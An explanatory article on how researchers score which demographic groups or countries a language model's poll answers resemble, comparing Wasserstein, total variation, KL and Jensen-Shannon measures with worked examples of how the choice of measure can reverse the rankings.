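# How the choice of similarity measure affects which demographic group a language model appears to match

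## How do researchers decide which group a language model's answers resemble?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the words so far. After a poll question with options A to D, it gives some probability to "A", some to "B", and so on. Researchers give the model questions that pollsters have already asked thousands of people. They compare the model's probabilities with the share of each demographic group (people over 65, say, or Catholics, or residents of Chile) that chose each option, and name the group that is closest. Findings such as "this model reflects the views of low-income Americans" are based on that comparison.

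The usual method comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The team built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, ran between 2017 and 2021. Because Pew records traits such as income, education, age, religion and political ideology, the team could sort respondents into 60 groups. They then put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. When they wrote that a model reflects opinions, they meant those of the people involved in making it, not the model's own. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) disputes what the method measures but also calls it the de facto standard.

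### From a poll question to a score

One Pew question asks how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. Respondents can answer "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" or "not at all", or refuse to answer. Researchers give a model the question and the lettered options, followed by "Answer:", and record the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next piece of text.

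Researchers receive these probabilities as logarithms. Santurkar and colleagues illustrate the method with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, whose values are −0.6 for A, −0.8 for B, −13.4 for C and −14.8 for D. Undoing the logarithm gives 0.549 for A, 0.449 for B and less than 0.00001 each for C and D. These add up to 0.998 rather than 1 because the model gives a little probability to other continuations, so the researchers divide each number by the total. The result is the model's answer distribution, the share of probability on each option, with 55 percent on "a great deal", 45 percent on "a fair amount" and practically nothing on the rest.

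Dividing by the total changes almost nothing here, but it can hide how much probability a model puts on text that isn't an answer. Santurkar and colleagues checked how much probability the nine models put on the answer letters and accepted an average of at least 30 percent. For a model near that minimum, the division discards most of the probability. The researchers also leave the refusal option out of the division and compare refusals separately. Human respondents refused 1.5 percent of the time, while the AI21 model j1-grande put 21 percent on refusal, roughly what an even split over five letters would give.

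A group's answer distribution is the share of the group that chose each option. Pew weights its respondents to correct for the kinds of people its sample misses, so the researchers calculate these shares by adding up weights instead of counting people. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) gives an example from one of the same polls, on how safe people consider their local community from crime. Among people who described their religion as "nothing in particular", 25.8 percent answered "very safe", 55.7 percent "somewhat safe", 14.6 percent "not too safe" and 3.9 percent "not at all safe".

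Those answers lean toward the safe end, and they are also fairly spread out. Normalized entropy puts a number on the spread. To get it, multiply each share by its own logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign, which gives the entropy; then divide by the logarithm of the number of options. For the crime question:

entropy = −(0.258 ln 0.258 + 0.557 ln 0.557 + 0.146 ln 0.146 + 0.039 ln 0.039) ≈ 1.08

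normalized entropy = 1.08 / ln 4 ≈ 0.78

Normalized entropy runs from 0, when everybody picks the same option, to 1, when every option has the same share (the uniform distribution). The gun answer of text-davinci-003 comes to 0.50, as would any 50–50 split between two of four options. A sharp distribution puts nearly all the weight on one option. With 99 percent on one of four options and the last 1 percent shared equally among the others, the normalized entropy is only 0.05. Entropy doesn't depend on which opinion people hold. If the crime answers were swapped, so that 25.8 percent felt not at all safe and 3.9 percent very safe, the normalized entropy would still be 0.78.

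The researchers then have to decide how far apart the two distributions are, and the type of question matters. The question about crime is ordinal because its options have a natural order, from very safe to not at all safe. A question about marital status is nominal because options such as married, widowed and divorced have no such order.

Pew's opinion questions are typically ordinal, and Santurkar and colleagues wanted a distance that respects the order. Suppose everybody in a group answers "a great deal" to the gun question. A model with all its probability on "a fair amount" is then nearly right, and a model with all of it on "not at all" is as wrong as it can be, yet several common measures place the two at the same distance from the group. The researchers therefore chose the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement of probability along the ordered options that turns one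 distribution into the other. Shifting everything by one option costs 1. Shifting everything from one end of N options to the other costs N − 1, the most possible. The score on a question is then

1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

so that 1 means identical distributions and 0 means opposite ends of the scale. The nearly right model scores 0.67 and the other one 0.

Pew sometimes lists a middle option such as "neither good nor bad" after "very good" and "very bad". The researchers first move it between the other two, so "very good" is at position 1, "neither good nor bad" at 1.5 and "very bad" at 2.

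The researchers average the scores over all questions to get the model's representativeness score for that group. They repeat this for every group and sort the results, usually within one trait at a time, such as income (five brackets), ideology (five categories) or education (six levels). They report the top group as the closest.

### What the scores looked like

None of the nine models is current any more, but their results still show what this kind of evidence consists of. The table compares ada, OpenAI's smallest model in the study, with text-davinci-003. Ada is a base model, meaning it learned only to predict text, while text-davinci-003 is a post-trained model, which OpenAI trained further with the help of human feedback.

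| Group | ada | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.692 |
| $30,000–$50,000 | 0.822 | 0.698 |
| $50,000–$75,000 | 0.816 | 0.702 |
| $75,000–$100,000 | 0.811 | 0.705 |
| $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.711 |
| Less than high school | 0.835 | 0.684 |
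| Postgraduate | 0.800 | 0.716 |

Scores for ada fall steadily as income rises, while scores for text-davinci-003 increase. The same reversal appears with education. On ideology, moderates score highest for ada and liberals score highest for text-davinci-003. Santurkar and colleagues summarized the pattern as a shift from lower-income, moderate, Protestant and Catholic groups toward liberal, educated and wealthy ones.

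The scores differ only slightly between income brackets. Between the poorest and the richest, ada's score changes by 0.026 and text-davinci-003's by 0.016. On a four-option question, moving about 8 in 100 answers one option further away would change the score by 0.026, and moving about 5 in 100 would change it by 0.016. The scores differ far more between models. For people with incomes under $30,000, ada and text-davinci-003 differ by 0.141. Each model also resembles even its closest bracket only loosely. Every one of the 60 groups was closer to the US population as a whole than any of the nine models was.

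The flip is also less general than the summary suggests. Five of the nine models were post-trained, and the richest bracket scores highest in only two of those five, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. For text-davinci-001, the poorest bracket scores highest, 0.716 to 0.710.

That last ranking changes when the options are reordered. As a robustness check, the team reran everything with the options shuffled, using one random order per question. They found the overall trends largely unchanged, and for most models the income order stays the same. But text-davinci-001 is now closest to the richest bracket, by 0.667 to 0.665. The shuffle also lowers text-davinci-002's score for the poorest bracket from 0.758 to 0.706, a drop twice as large as any income gap in the table.

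The group each model most resembled varied by topic. For each model, the researchers calculated the share of topics on which the closest group was also the closest group overall. This share ranged from 0.39 for text-ada-001 to 0.62 for ada. Although text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 lean liberal, their answers on religion were closest to those of conservatives.

### Why these groups?

Santurkar and colleagues suggested that base models may all imitate a similar pool of writers because they learn from snapshots of the internet. For OpenAI's post-trained models, they pointed to the crowdworkers whose ratings guided the training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that, among some of these workers, 52.6 percent were Southeast Asian, 47.4 percent were between 25 and 34, and about nine in ten had a university degree. The sample was tiny, since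 the companion survey on job satisfaction had 19 respondents and the demographic percentages are all multiples of one nineteenth. Santurkar and colleagues declined to conclude that their method had recovered the makeup of the workforce, because OpenAI had not disclosed who worked on its commercial models.

The age results fit the crowdworker explanation poorly. People aged 65 and over scored low across the models, and the researchers connected this with the near absence of anyone that old among the crowdworkers. But ada, which no crowdworker had rated, has its lowest age score with this group, at 0.800 against 0.828 for those aged 18 to 29. For text-davinci-003, which the raters could have influenced, all four age groups score between 0.696 and 0.702, and the oldest group is not the lowest. Older people may write less on the internet, so training data could still explain ada's result. However,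 the researchers tested neither explanation, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat both as conjectures. They trace the rankings to how evenly each group spreads its own answers.

In the original study, text-davinci-003 put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option for most questions. Human groups seldom agree that much, even when they lean heavily one way, so a model with so little spread will score poorly against any group with a normal amount of disagreement. To test whether the model's answers matched the most common answers of some group, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened the human distributions too, until each group's most common answer, its modal view, had nearly all the weight. On the crime question above, the non-religious group would become close to 100 percent "somewhat safe".

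On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 matched the modal views of liberals and moderates. For example, the model put approval of Joe Biden at 99 percent, a level the researchers called close to caricature. The same output represents Democrats very well if it is compared only with their modal views, but poorly if it is compared with the full range of their answers.

### The same method for countries

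Esin Durmus, a co-author of the OpinionQA study, soon led a similar project at the AI company Anthropic. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues compared one of Anthropic's post-trained models with the populations of different countries instead of US demographic groups. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, of which 2,203 come from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic study of beliefs around the world. As before, they recorded the model's probabilities over the options, computed the share of respondents in each country who chose each option, and averaged the similarity between the two over the questions.

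Durmus and colleagues, however, used a different similarity measure, 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. This measure is symmetric and bounded, and is built from how far each of two distributions lies from their average. It doesn't depend on the order of the options. They put little emphasis on the choice and described their method as "agnostic to the specific metric used".

The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions did not change this. When asked in Russian, the model still answered more like Americans than Russians. The team also found sharp answers like those of text-davinci-003. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model put 1.35 percent on the economy, which 41.2 percent of Americans and 83.1 percent of Russians chose. The model therefore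 differed from Americans by about 40 points on this question, even though the United States was among the closest countries overall.

Researchers still use this method, with variations. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) keeps the token probabilities and the average Wasserstein distance, and adds the distance between human and random answers as a baseline. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance only for questions with ordered answers. For nominal questions, whose answers have no order, it uses total variation distance, which is the share of probability that must move to make the two distributions match, regardless of how far it moves.

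Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, kept the OpinionQA score but changed how they obtained the answers. They asked each model to state percentages directly for 144 questions from the World Values Survey, then compared the results with those from 66 countries. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored near its highest with the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and near its lowest with Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788).

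As a baseline, Liu and colleagues also averaged the human answers across countries and scored this average against each country, just as they had scored the models. This average matched Chile better than DeepSeek-R1 did, so Chile's high place in the model's ranking need not mean that the model has learned anything specific to Chile. Some groups are easier to match than others, and a ranking by raw score does not separate this from what the model has learned about them.

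## What does each similarity measure count as close?

Suppose a model gives each of four ordered options 25 percent, and researchers compare it with two groups. In the polarized group, 45 percent choose each end of the scale and 5 percent choose each middle option. The other group leans toward the first option, with shares of 40, 35, 15 and 10 percent. The polarized group is closer to the model by Wasserstein distance, the measure behind the OpinionQA scores, but the leaning group is closer by the other measures in the table.

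| Measure | Polarized group | Leaning group | Uses option order | Symmetric | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | **0.40** | 0.55 | yes | yes | 0 to 3 on four options |
| Total variation distance | 0.40 | **0.25** | no | yes | 0 to 1 |
| KL divergence, model to group | 0.51 | **0.16** | no | no | 0 to infinity |
| KL divergence, group to model | 0.37 | **0.14** | no | no | 0 to infinity |
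| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.32 | **0.19** | no | yes | 0 to 0.83 |

Smaller numbers mean a closer match, and bold marks the closer group. The last three rows use natural logarithms, so the KL figures are in units called nats. Every row uses the same model, question and human answers, so the reversal comes entirely from the formulas.

### How far do the answers have to move?

Finding the least total movement between two distributions, which is what Wasserstein distance measures, sounds as if it needs a search, but for options on a line there is a shortcut, which Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, include in their review of ten such measures:

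Wasserstein distance = sum of the gaps between cumulative shares

A cumulative share is the share of answers on a given option or any option before it.

| | Option 1 | Options 1–2 | Options 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform model | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Polarized group | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Leaning group | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The polarized group's cumulative shares differ from the model's by 0.20, 0 and 0.20, which add up to 0.40. The leaning group's differ by 0.15, 0.25 and 0.15, which add up to 0.55. The fourth cumulative share is always 1, so it adds nothing to either total.

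Each gap is the net amount of probability that has to cross the boundary between two neighbouring options. The polarized group has 20 percentage points too many at each end, so making it uniform means moving 20 points one step inward from each end. Nothing crosses the middle, because the group and the model both have half their answers on each side. The leaning group has its whole surplus in the first two options and its whole shortage in the last two, so 25 points have to cross the middle.

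Total variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move. Dividing Wasserstein distance by it gives the average length of a move, which is 1 step for the polarized group and 2.2 steps for the leaning group. More of the polarized group's answers have to change, but each one changes only to an adjacent option.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tests language models as stand-ins for people making business decisions, and splits the gap between model and human answers into a mismatch in the average and a mismatch in the spread. Here, the polarized group's average answer is 2.5, the same as the model's, so its distance from the model comes entirely from the mismatch in spread. The leaning group's average is 1.95, and the 0.55 difference between that and the model's average accounts for its entire Wasserstein distance.

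The same formula works on longer scales. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, applied it to a World Values Survey question about the importance of God, which people answer from 1 to 10. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37 percent answered 10. When told to answer as such a man, the Polish model Bielik-11B answered 5 about 90 percent of the time. The sum of the nine gaps, divided by its maximum of 9, was 0.365, so the model's answers would have to move about 3.3 points on average to match the men's.

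An option that nobody chose leaves the cumulative share unchanged, so the sum for Wasserstein distance can be computed as usual.

### How many answers have to change?

Total variation distance has the simplest formula of the four measures:

total variation distance = ½ × sum over options of |model share − group share|

The sum of the differences is halved because it counts any probability moved from one option to another twice, as a shortage on the first and a surplus on the second. The polarized group differs from the model by 0.20 on each of the four options, so its distance is 0.40. The leaning group differs by 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15, so its distance is 0.25.

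Gibbs and Su also give an equivalent definition of total variation as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of options. For the polarized group, that set is the two end options, which account for 90 percent of the group's answers and 50 percent of the model's. For the leaning group, it is the first two options, which account for 75 percent of the group's answers and 50 percent of the model's. Wasserstein distance equals total variation if the distance between any two different options is set to 1, whether they are adjacent or at opposite ends of the scale.

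When a question has four evenly spaced options, turning one distribution of answers into another means moving some answers by one to three steps each. The Wasserstein distance, measured in steps, is therefore between one and three times the total variation distance, a special case of a bound that Gibbs and Su prove. So the two measures can disagree about which group is closer to the model only if the groups' total variation distances from it are within a factor of three of each other. On a ten-point scale the factor is nine, so the measures can disagree in many more cases.

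Total variation also does not depend on how the differences are spread across the options. Gibbs and Su show this with ten options and two distributions that use only the first five. One gives 60 percent to a single option and 10 percent to each of the other four, while the other gives 20 percent to each of the five. Both have a total variation distance of 0.5 from uniform, because half of the answers would have to move to make either one uniform. Their KL divergences to uniform differ, at 1.075 for the first and 0.693 for the second.

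An option that nobody in a group chose has no special effect on total variation distance either. If the share of the group who choose an option falls from 1 percent to zero, the distance changes by at most 0.01.

### How well does one distribution predict the other?

KL divergence comes from information theory, and its formula is

KL(P to Q) = sum over options of P's share × ln(P's share / Q's share)

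KL divergence measures how much more surprising answers drawn at random from P are, on average, when forecast with Q's probabilities instead of P's own. The surprise at each answer is minus the logarithm of its forecast probability.

KL from group to model therefore corresponds to using the model to forecast the answers of people drawn from the group, while KL from model to group corresponds to using the group's shares to forecast answers drawn from the model.

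For the uniform model and the polarized group, KL from model to group has these terms:

2 × 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.45) + 2 × 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.05) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

The whole positive part comes from the two middle options, which only one person in ten chose. In the leaning group, every option has a share of at least 10 percent, so the group's total is only 0.16.

Rare answers can dominate the divergence in this direction. With a uniform model over four options, an option that 1 percent of a group chose adds 0.80 nats. The option adds 1.38 nats if 0.1 percent chose it and 1.96 if 0.01 percent did, and if nobody in the group chose it, the divergence is infinite. Researchers can avoid infinity by replacing the zero with a small made-up share, but the result then depends on the share they pick. Using 0.00001 instead of 0.001 adds about 1.15 nats, more than twice the largest KL figure in the first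 table.

In the other direction, from group to model, an option that nobody in the group chose adds nothing to the divergence. The divergence can become large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that people did choose. On the gun violence question from the OpinionQA study, text-davinci-003 gave "not too much" a probability of less than 0.00001. If 10 percent of a group chose that answer, it alone would add more than 0.9 nats.

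Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, warned that swapping the two distributions could change the conclusion about whom a model represents. A small example confirms this. The model again spreads its answers evenly over the four options. Group A's shares are 33, 33, 33 and 1 percent, and Group B's are 61, 13, 13 and 13 percent.

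| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| KL, group to uniform | **0.243** | 0.289 |
| KL, uniform to group | 0.597 | **0.267** |
| Total variation distance | **0.24** | 0.36 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.278 | **0.260** |
| Wasserstein distance, options in the order listed | **0.48** | 0.72 |

KL divergence from group to uniform weights each option by the share of the group that chose it, so group A's nearly empty option hardly counts and group A is closer to uniform. KL divergence from uniform to group weights every option at 25 percent, so the same option adds 0.80 nats to group A's divergence and group B is closer. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon distance also disagree about which group is closer, although neither uses the order of the options, so differences in how measures treat order can't be the only source of reversals.

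Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used KL from model to group. Their 25 questions come from the American Community Survey, a census survey, and they preferred KL to Wasserstein distance because most of those questions are nominal. For a model close to uniform, rare human answers count more in this direction than in the reverse. One question, for example, asks whether the person gave birth in the past 12 months, and nearly everyone gives the same answer.

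Their choice of direction does have a practical advantage. OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely continuations, so the researchers had to estimate any missing answer probabilities. A tiny model share adds almost nothing to the result in the direction they chose, whereas in the reverse direction the result could have depended heavily on those estimates.

### What does averaging the two distributions change?

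Jensen-Shannon distance avoids both infinity and the choice of direction by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ KL(model to average) + ½ KL(group to average)

Jensen-Shannon distance = square root of the divergence

For the polarized group, the average with the uniform model is (0.35, 0.15, 0.15, 0.35). The KL divergence to this average is 0.087 from the model and 0.116 from the group. The mean of the two divergences is 0.102, and its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0.32. For the leaning group, the average is (0.325, 0.30, 0.20, 0.175), the divergences are 0.034 and 0.038, and the distance is 0.19.

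The average is never zero on an option that either side uses, so the result is always finite. With natural logarithms, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69, and the distance can't exceed 0.83. With base-2 logarithms, both have a maximum of 1, and the distances in the example become 0.38 and 0.23. Changing the base rescales every distance by the same factor, so it can't change which group is closest, but it does change what a score means. For completely different answers, the similarity that Durmus and colleagues used, 1 minus the distance, is 0 with base-2 logarithms and 0.17 with natural logarithms.

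Whether a paper reports the divergence or its square root, the distance, also affects how to read its results. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), which compares human opinions with the models that developers use to score answers during training, uses the distance and notes that the divergence is more common. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) uses the divergence. The polarized group is at 0.32 by the distance and 0.10 by the divergence.

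Rare options still have a large, though now limited, influence on the Jensen-Shannon distance. Suppose everyone in a group chose the same option, and a model puts 99 percent on that option and 1 percent on refusal. The distance is about 0.06. If the same 1 percent moves between two options that each have half the answers, the distance is about 0.007. Total variation is 0.01 in both cases.

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, warn that this sensitivity to rare categories may exaggerate differences. For OpinionQA questions, they calculated Wasserstein distance without refusals and Jensen-Shannon distance with refusals included. Any disagreement between the two results could therefore come partly from refusals, which people seldom choose.

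They also reported the plain average of the two distances, as a balance between using the order and ignoring it. The average is 0.26 for the polarized group and 0.21 for the leaning group, so the leaning group is closest, as with Jensen-Shannon alone. This is because the Jensen-Shannon distances are larger than the Wasserstein distances, even after scaling both to a maximum of 1, so they influence the average more despite the equal weights.

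### Are the options really in order, and evenly spaced?

Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance so that, if everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" counts as closer than one that answers "not at all". Total variation is 1 for both models, Jensen-Shannon distance is at its maximum, and KL divergence is infinite in either direction. These three measures ignore the order of the options, so when two distributions have no option in common, they give the same value however far apart the answers are.

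This matters most for sharp distributions, in which the model puts nearly all its probability on one option. These distributions often overlap little with a group's answers, but the model's option may be next to the group's usual answer or at the far end of the scale.

To calculate Wasserstein distances, Santurkar and colleagues numbered the options 1, 2, 3 and 4. This assumes that the step from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" is as large as the step from "a fair amount" to "not too much", which nothing in the survey establishes. The assumption can change whether the polarized or the leaning group is closer. If the two outer steps stay at length 1 and the middle step varies, the polarized group's distance stays at 0.40, because none of its probability crosses the middle. The leaning group's distance is 0.30 plus 0.25 times the length of the middle step, so it becomes the closer match if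 the middle step is shorter than 0.4.

On a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the middle step takes a person from agreeing to disagreeing, so it is probably longer than the other steps, not shorter. Doubling it would raise the leaning group's distance to 0.80 and strengthen the original result. Equal spacing is therefore a safe enough assumption for this pair of groups, but for other pairs a much smaller change in spacing could reverse the result.

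OpinionQA places hedging answers such as "no difference" in the middle of the scale, which is another decision about spacing. Of the 158 gender-related questions that Merzlyakova and colleagues selected, 84 have only two answers besides the hedge. The largest possible distance on such a question is 1, but the published OpinionQA formula divides by the number of options minus one, which is 2. Taken literally, the formula can't give a score below 0.5 on these questions. Merzlyakova and colleagues instead divide by the actual length of the scale.

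The spacing between answers is only meaningful if the answers have an order. Santurkar and colleagues described survey answers as typically ordinal, but Merzlyakova and colleagues reported that only about 40 percent of the answer sets in OpinionQA are clearly ordinal. The rest are weakly ordered or unordered. For example, one question asks whether a woman who wants to reach a top position in business is better off having children early in her career, waiting until she is established, or not having children. The dataset codes these answers 1, 2 and 3, so having children early counts as twice as far from having none as from waiting.

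On a nominal question, the order in which the survey lists the options can decide which group is closer to the model under Wasserstein distance. If the four options in the example of the polarized and leaning groups had no natural order, the survey could list the fourth option second. The polarized group's shares would then be (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05), and its distance from the uniform model would double to 0.80. The leaning group's shares would be (0.40, 0.10, 0.35, 0.15), and its distance would fall to 0.25. The leaning group would be far closer, although no one's answers had changed. Total variation, KL and Jensen-Shannon give the same results in any order.

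The Kolmogorov distance uses the order of the answers without assuming they are equally spaced. It is the largest gap between cumulative shares, and Gibbs and Su note that stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change it. In the example, the largest gap is 0.20 for the polarized group and 0.25 for the leaning group, so the polarized group is closer, as it is under Wasserstein distance. However, the Kolmogorov distance ignores all the other gaps.

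Hong and colleagues used this distance in a significance test, after objecting that the choice of measure can be arbitrary and that answers A to D often have no meaningful distance between them. Their test still requires ordered answers, but they paired it with a second test, similar to a chi-squared test, that doesn't. Both tests assess whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution, not which group is closest. The result also depends on the number of answers. At the usual 5 percent threshold, with equal numbers of human and model answers, the leaning group's gap of 0.25 becomes significant at about 60 answers each and the polarized group's gap of 0.20 at about 93.

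### Which measure suits which question?

Wasserstein distance fits best when the answers are quantities. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* uses it for prices, bids and order sizes, where being wrong by ten units is worse than being wrong by one. It is also reasonable for rating scales if the researchers can defend the spacing between answer options, or at least check that their result holds under other spacings.

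For nominal questions, total variation is the easiest to interpret because it gives the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Jensen-Shannon distance suits researchers who want missing minority answers to count for more. KL from group to model suits forecasting what members of a group will answer, provided the model gives every option a realistic probability. KL from model to group is risky for ranking small groups because a single option that no respondent in the group chose can make the result infinite.

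Most surveys contain several kinds of question, but researchers have often chosen one measure for a whole dataset. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) used Wasserstein distance for OpinionQA and Jensen-Shannon distance for GlobalOpinionQA, on the grounds that GlobalOpinionQA has no ordinal scores and its answer options are generally unordered. But Durmus and colleagues printed a sample question from GlobalOpinionQA whose answers run from "agree strongly" to "strongly disagree", followed by "don't know". Jensen-Shannon distance can include "don't know", which has no place on the scale, but it ignores the order of the other four answers.

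*Reward Model Perspectives* and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* both avoid this by choosing the measure separately for each question. Only 18 of the 193 World Values Survey questions in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* were nominal, so a measure that ignores the order of the answers would have discarded information on the other 175.

Mixing measures can give questions unequal weight, though. For the same pair of distributions, Wasserstein distance scaled to a maximum of 1 is never larger than total variation and is often much smaller. For the polarized group, the Wasserstein distance is 0.13 and the total variation is 0.40. In an average over both kinds of question, a nominal question can therefore raise the result three times as much as an ordinal question with identical shares.

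## Why does a near-uniform model seem closest to groups with evenly spread answers?

A model that gives every option the same share answers every question the same way. Researchers can still compute its distance to each group, and some group will be closest. But only the groups differ between comparisons, so the ranking describes the groups rather than the model.

The direction of a group's views doesn't affect its distance to the uniform model either. If the non-religious group's answers to the crime question ran in the opposite order, that distance would stay the same under all the measures described so far.

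### Where does entropy come in?

For KL divergence from group to model, the link with entropy is exact. Let p be the group's share on an option and k the number of options. The uniform model's share is always 1/k, so

KL(group to uniform) = sum of p × ln(p ÷ 1/k)

= sum of p × ln p + ln k

= ln k − entropy of the group

The ln k comes out of the sum because the group's shares add up to 1. In terms of normalized entropy, the result is

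KL(group to uniform) = ln k × (1 − normalized entropy)

The non-religious group has a normalized entropy of 0.78 on the crime question, so its divergence from uniform is 1.386 × 0.22, or about 0.30. On any one question, ranking groups by this divergence gives the same order as ranking them by entropy, starting with the group whose answers are most evenly spread.

Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence*, use this identity to measure how far a distribution is from uniform by its entropy. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also state the identity, but they write k instead of ln k. This error changes the size of the divergence but not the order of the groups on a question.

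Over a whole survey, the average of ln k is the same for every group, so the average divergence ranks groups by their average unnormalized entropy. Questions with more options have more influence on this ranking, because a ten-option question can add up to 2.30 nats to a group's total and a yes-or-no question at most 0.69.

### Why do the other measures follow entropy only roughly?

The identity doesn't hold for KL from model to group, the direction that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used in their census experiment. For a uniform model, that divergence is

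KL(uniform to group) = −ln k − average of ln p over the options

This average gives every option the same weight, so one rare answer can put a group far from uniform while barely lowering its entropy. This happened with the group whose shares were 33, 33, 33 and 1 percent.

The direction of the KL divergence hardly matters if no answer is rare. When there are k possible answers and every share is close to 1/k, the KL divergence in either direction is approximately k/2 times the sum of the squared differences from 1/k, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about a quarter of that. For a group with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, the KL divergence between the group and the uniform distribution is 0.020 in either direction.

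Total variation distance ignores how the differences are spread over the options, so it can rank groups' closeness to uniform in the opposite order from entropy. Suppose one group's shares are 50, 25, 25 and 0 percent, and another's are 40, 40, 10 and 10 percent. The first group has the lower normalized entropy, 0.75 against 0.86, but it is closer to uniform by total variation, 0.25 against 0.30. Sason and Verdú give bounds on the total variation distance from uniform that is possible at a given entropy. Converted to the scale used here, on which the maximum is 1, their bounds put a group with four options and a normalized entropy of 0.8 between 0.20 and 0.37 from uniform.

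Sorting each group's shares from largest to smallest and computing running totals shows whether such a reversal is possible. If one group's running total is never above the other's, that group is at least as close to uniform by total variation, Jensen-Shannon distance and KL in both directions, and its entropy is at least as high. In the last example the running totals cross, so the measures can rank the groups differently. The 50 percent group has the higher total after one option, with 50 against 40, but the lower total after two, with 75 against 80.

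The check fails for Wasserstein distance because sorting the shares discards the order of the options, which this measure depends on. The polarized group has 45 percent of its answers at each end and 5 percent on each middle option. If 30 points move from the last option to the second, the shares become 45, 35, 5 and 15 percent. Normalized entropy rises from 0.73 to 0.84, but the Wasserstein distance from uniform also rises, from 0.40 to 0.60, because 80 percent of the answers are now in the first half of the scale. Under this measure, a near-uniform model therefore seems closest to groups whose answers are balanced along the scale. These groups often have high entropy, but not always.

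### How much information can the effect hide?

Real models are rarely exactly uniform, but small departures can't reorder groups whose distances from uniform clearly differ. If a model's total variation distance from uniform is ε, its distance to any group is within ε of the uniform distribution's distance to that group. Two groups can therefore switch order only if their distances from uniform differ by no more than 2ε. The same is true of Wasserstein distance, with ε measured in steps.

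A larger departure can still leave the ranking unchanged, even when everything that distinguishes the model from a uniform one comes from a single group. Suppose Group A's shares are 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, and Group B's are 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20. The model is a mixture of Group A's answers, with weight w, and the uniform distribution, with weight 1 − w. It contains nothing from Group B. Its shares are

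0.25 + 0.45w, 0.25 − 0.05w, 0.25 − 0.18w, 0.25 − 0.22w

At w = 0 the model is uniform, and at w = 1 it matches Group A perfectly. On every option, the gap between the model and Group A is 1 − w times the gap between uniform and Group A. Since Group A's total variation distance from uniform is 0.45,

total variation to A = 0.45 × (1 − w)

Once w is above about 0.28, the model exceeds Group B only on the first option. Total variation is equal to that excess:

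total variation to B = (0.25 + 0.45w) − 0.30 = 0.45w − 0.05

The two distances are equal when 0.45 − 0.45w = 0.45w − 0.05, which gives w = 5/9, or about 0.56. Below a weight of 0.28, Group B's distance follows a different formula, but it is never more than 0.10, while Group A's is at least 0.32. The model is therefore closer to Group B until Group A's answers make up about 56 percent of it.

For Wasserstein distance, Group A's cumulative shares are 0.70, 0.90 and 0.97, which exceed the uniform ones by 0.45, 0.40 and 0.22, or 1.07 in total. Group B's are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80, which exceed the uniform ones by 0.20 in total. Once w is above 0.25, all of the model's cumulative shares are at or above Group B's, so

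Wasserstein to A = 1.07 × (1 − w)

Wasserstein to B = 1.07w − 0.20

These are equal at w = 1.27/2.14, about 0.59.

| Weight on A's answers | Total variation to A | Total variation to B | Wasserstein to A | Wasserstein to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | **0.10** | 1.07 | **0.20** |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | **0.07** | 0.80 | **0.07** |
| 0.50 | 0.23 | **0.18** | 0.54 | **0.34** |
| 0.60 | **0.18** | 0.22 | **0.43** | 0.44 |
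| 0.75 | **0.11** | 0.29 | **0.27** | 0.60 |

As the weight rises from 0 to 0.25, the model gains information about Group A and also moves closer to Group B. Both groups lean toward the first option, though Group B does so only slightly, so the first small step toward Group A's views is also a step toward Group B's.

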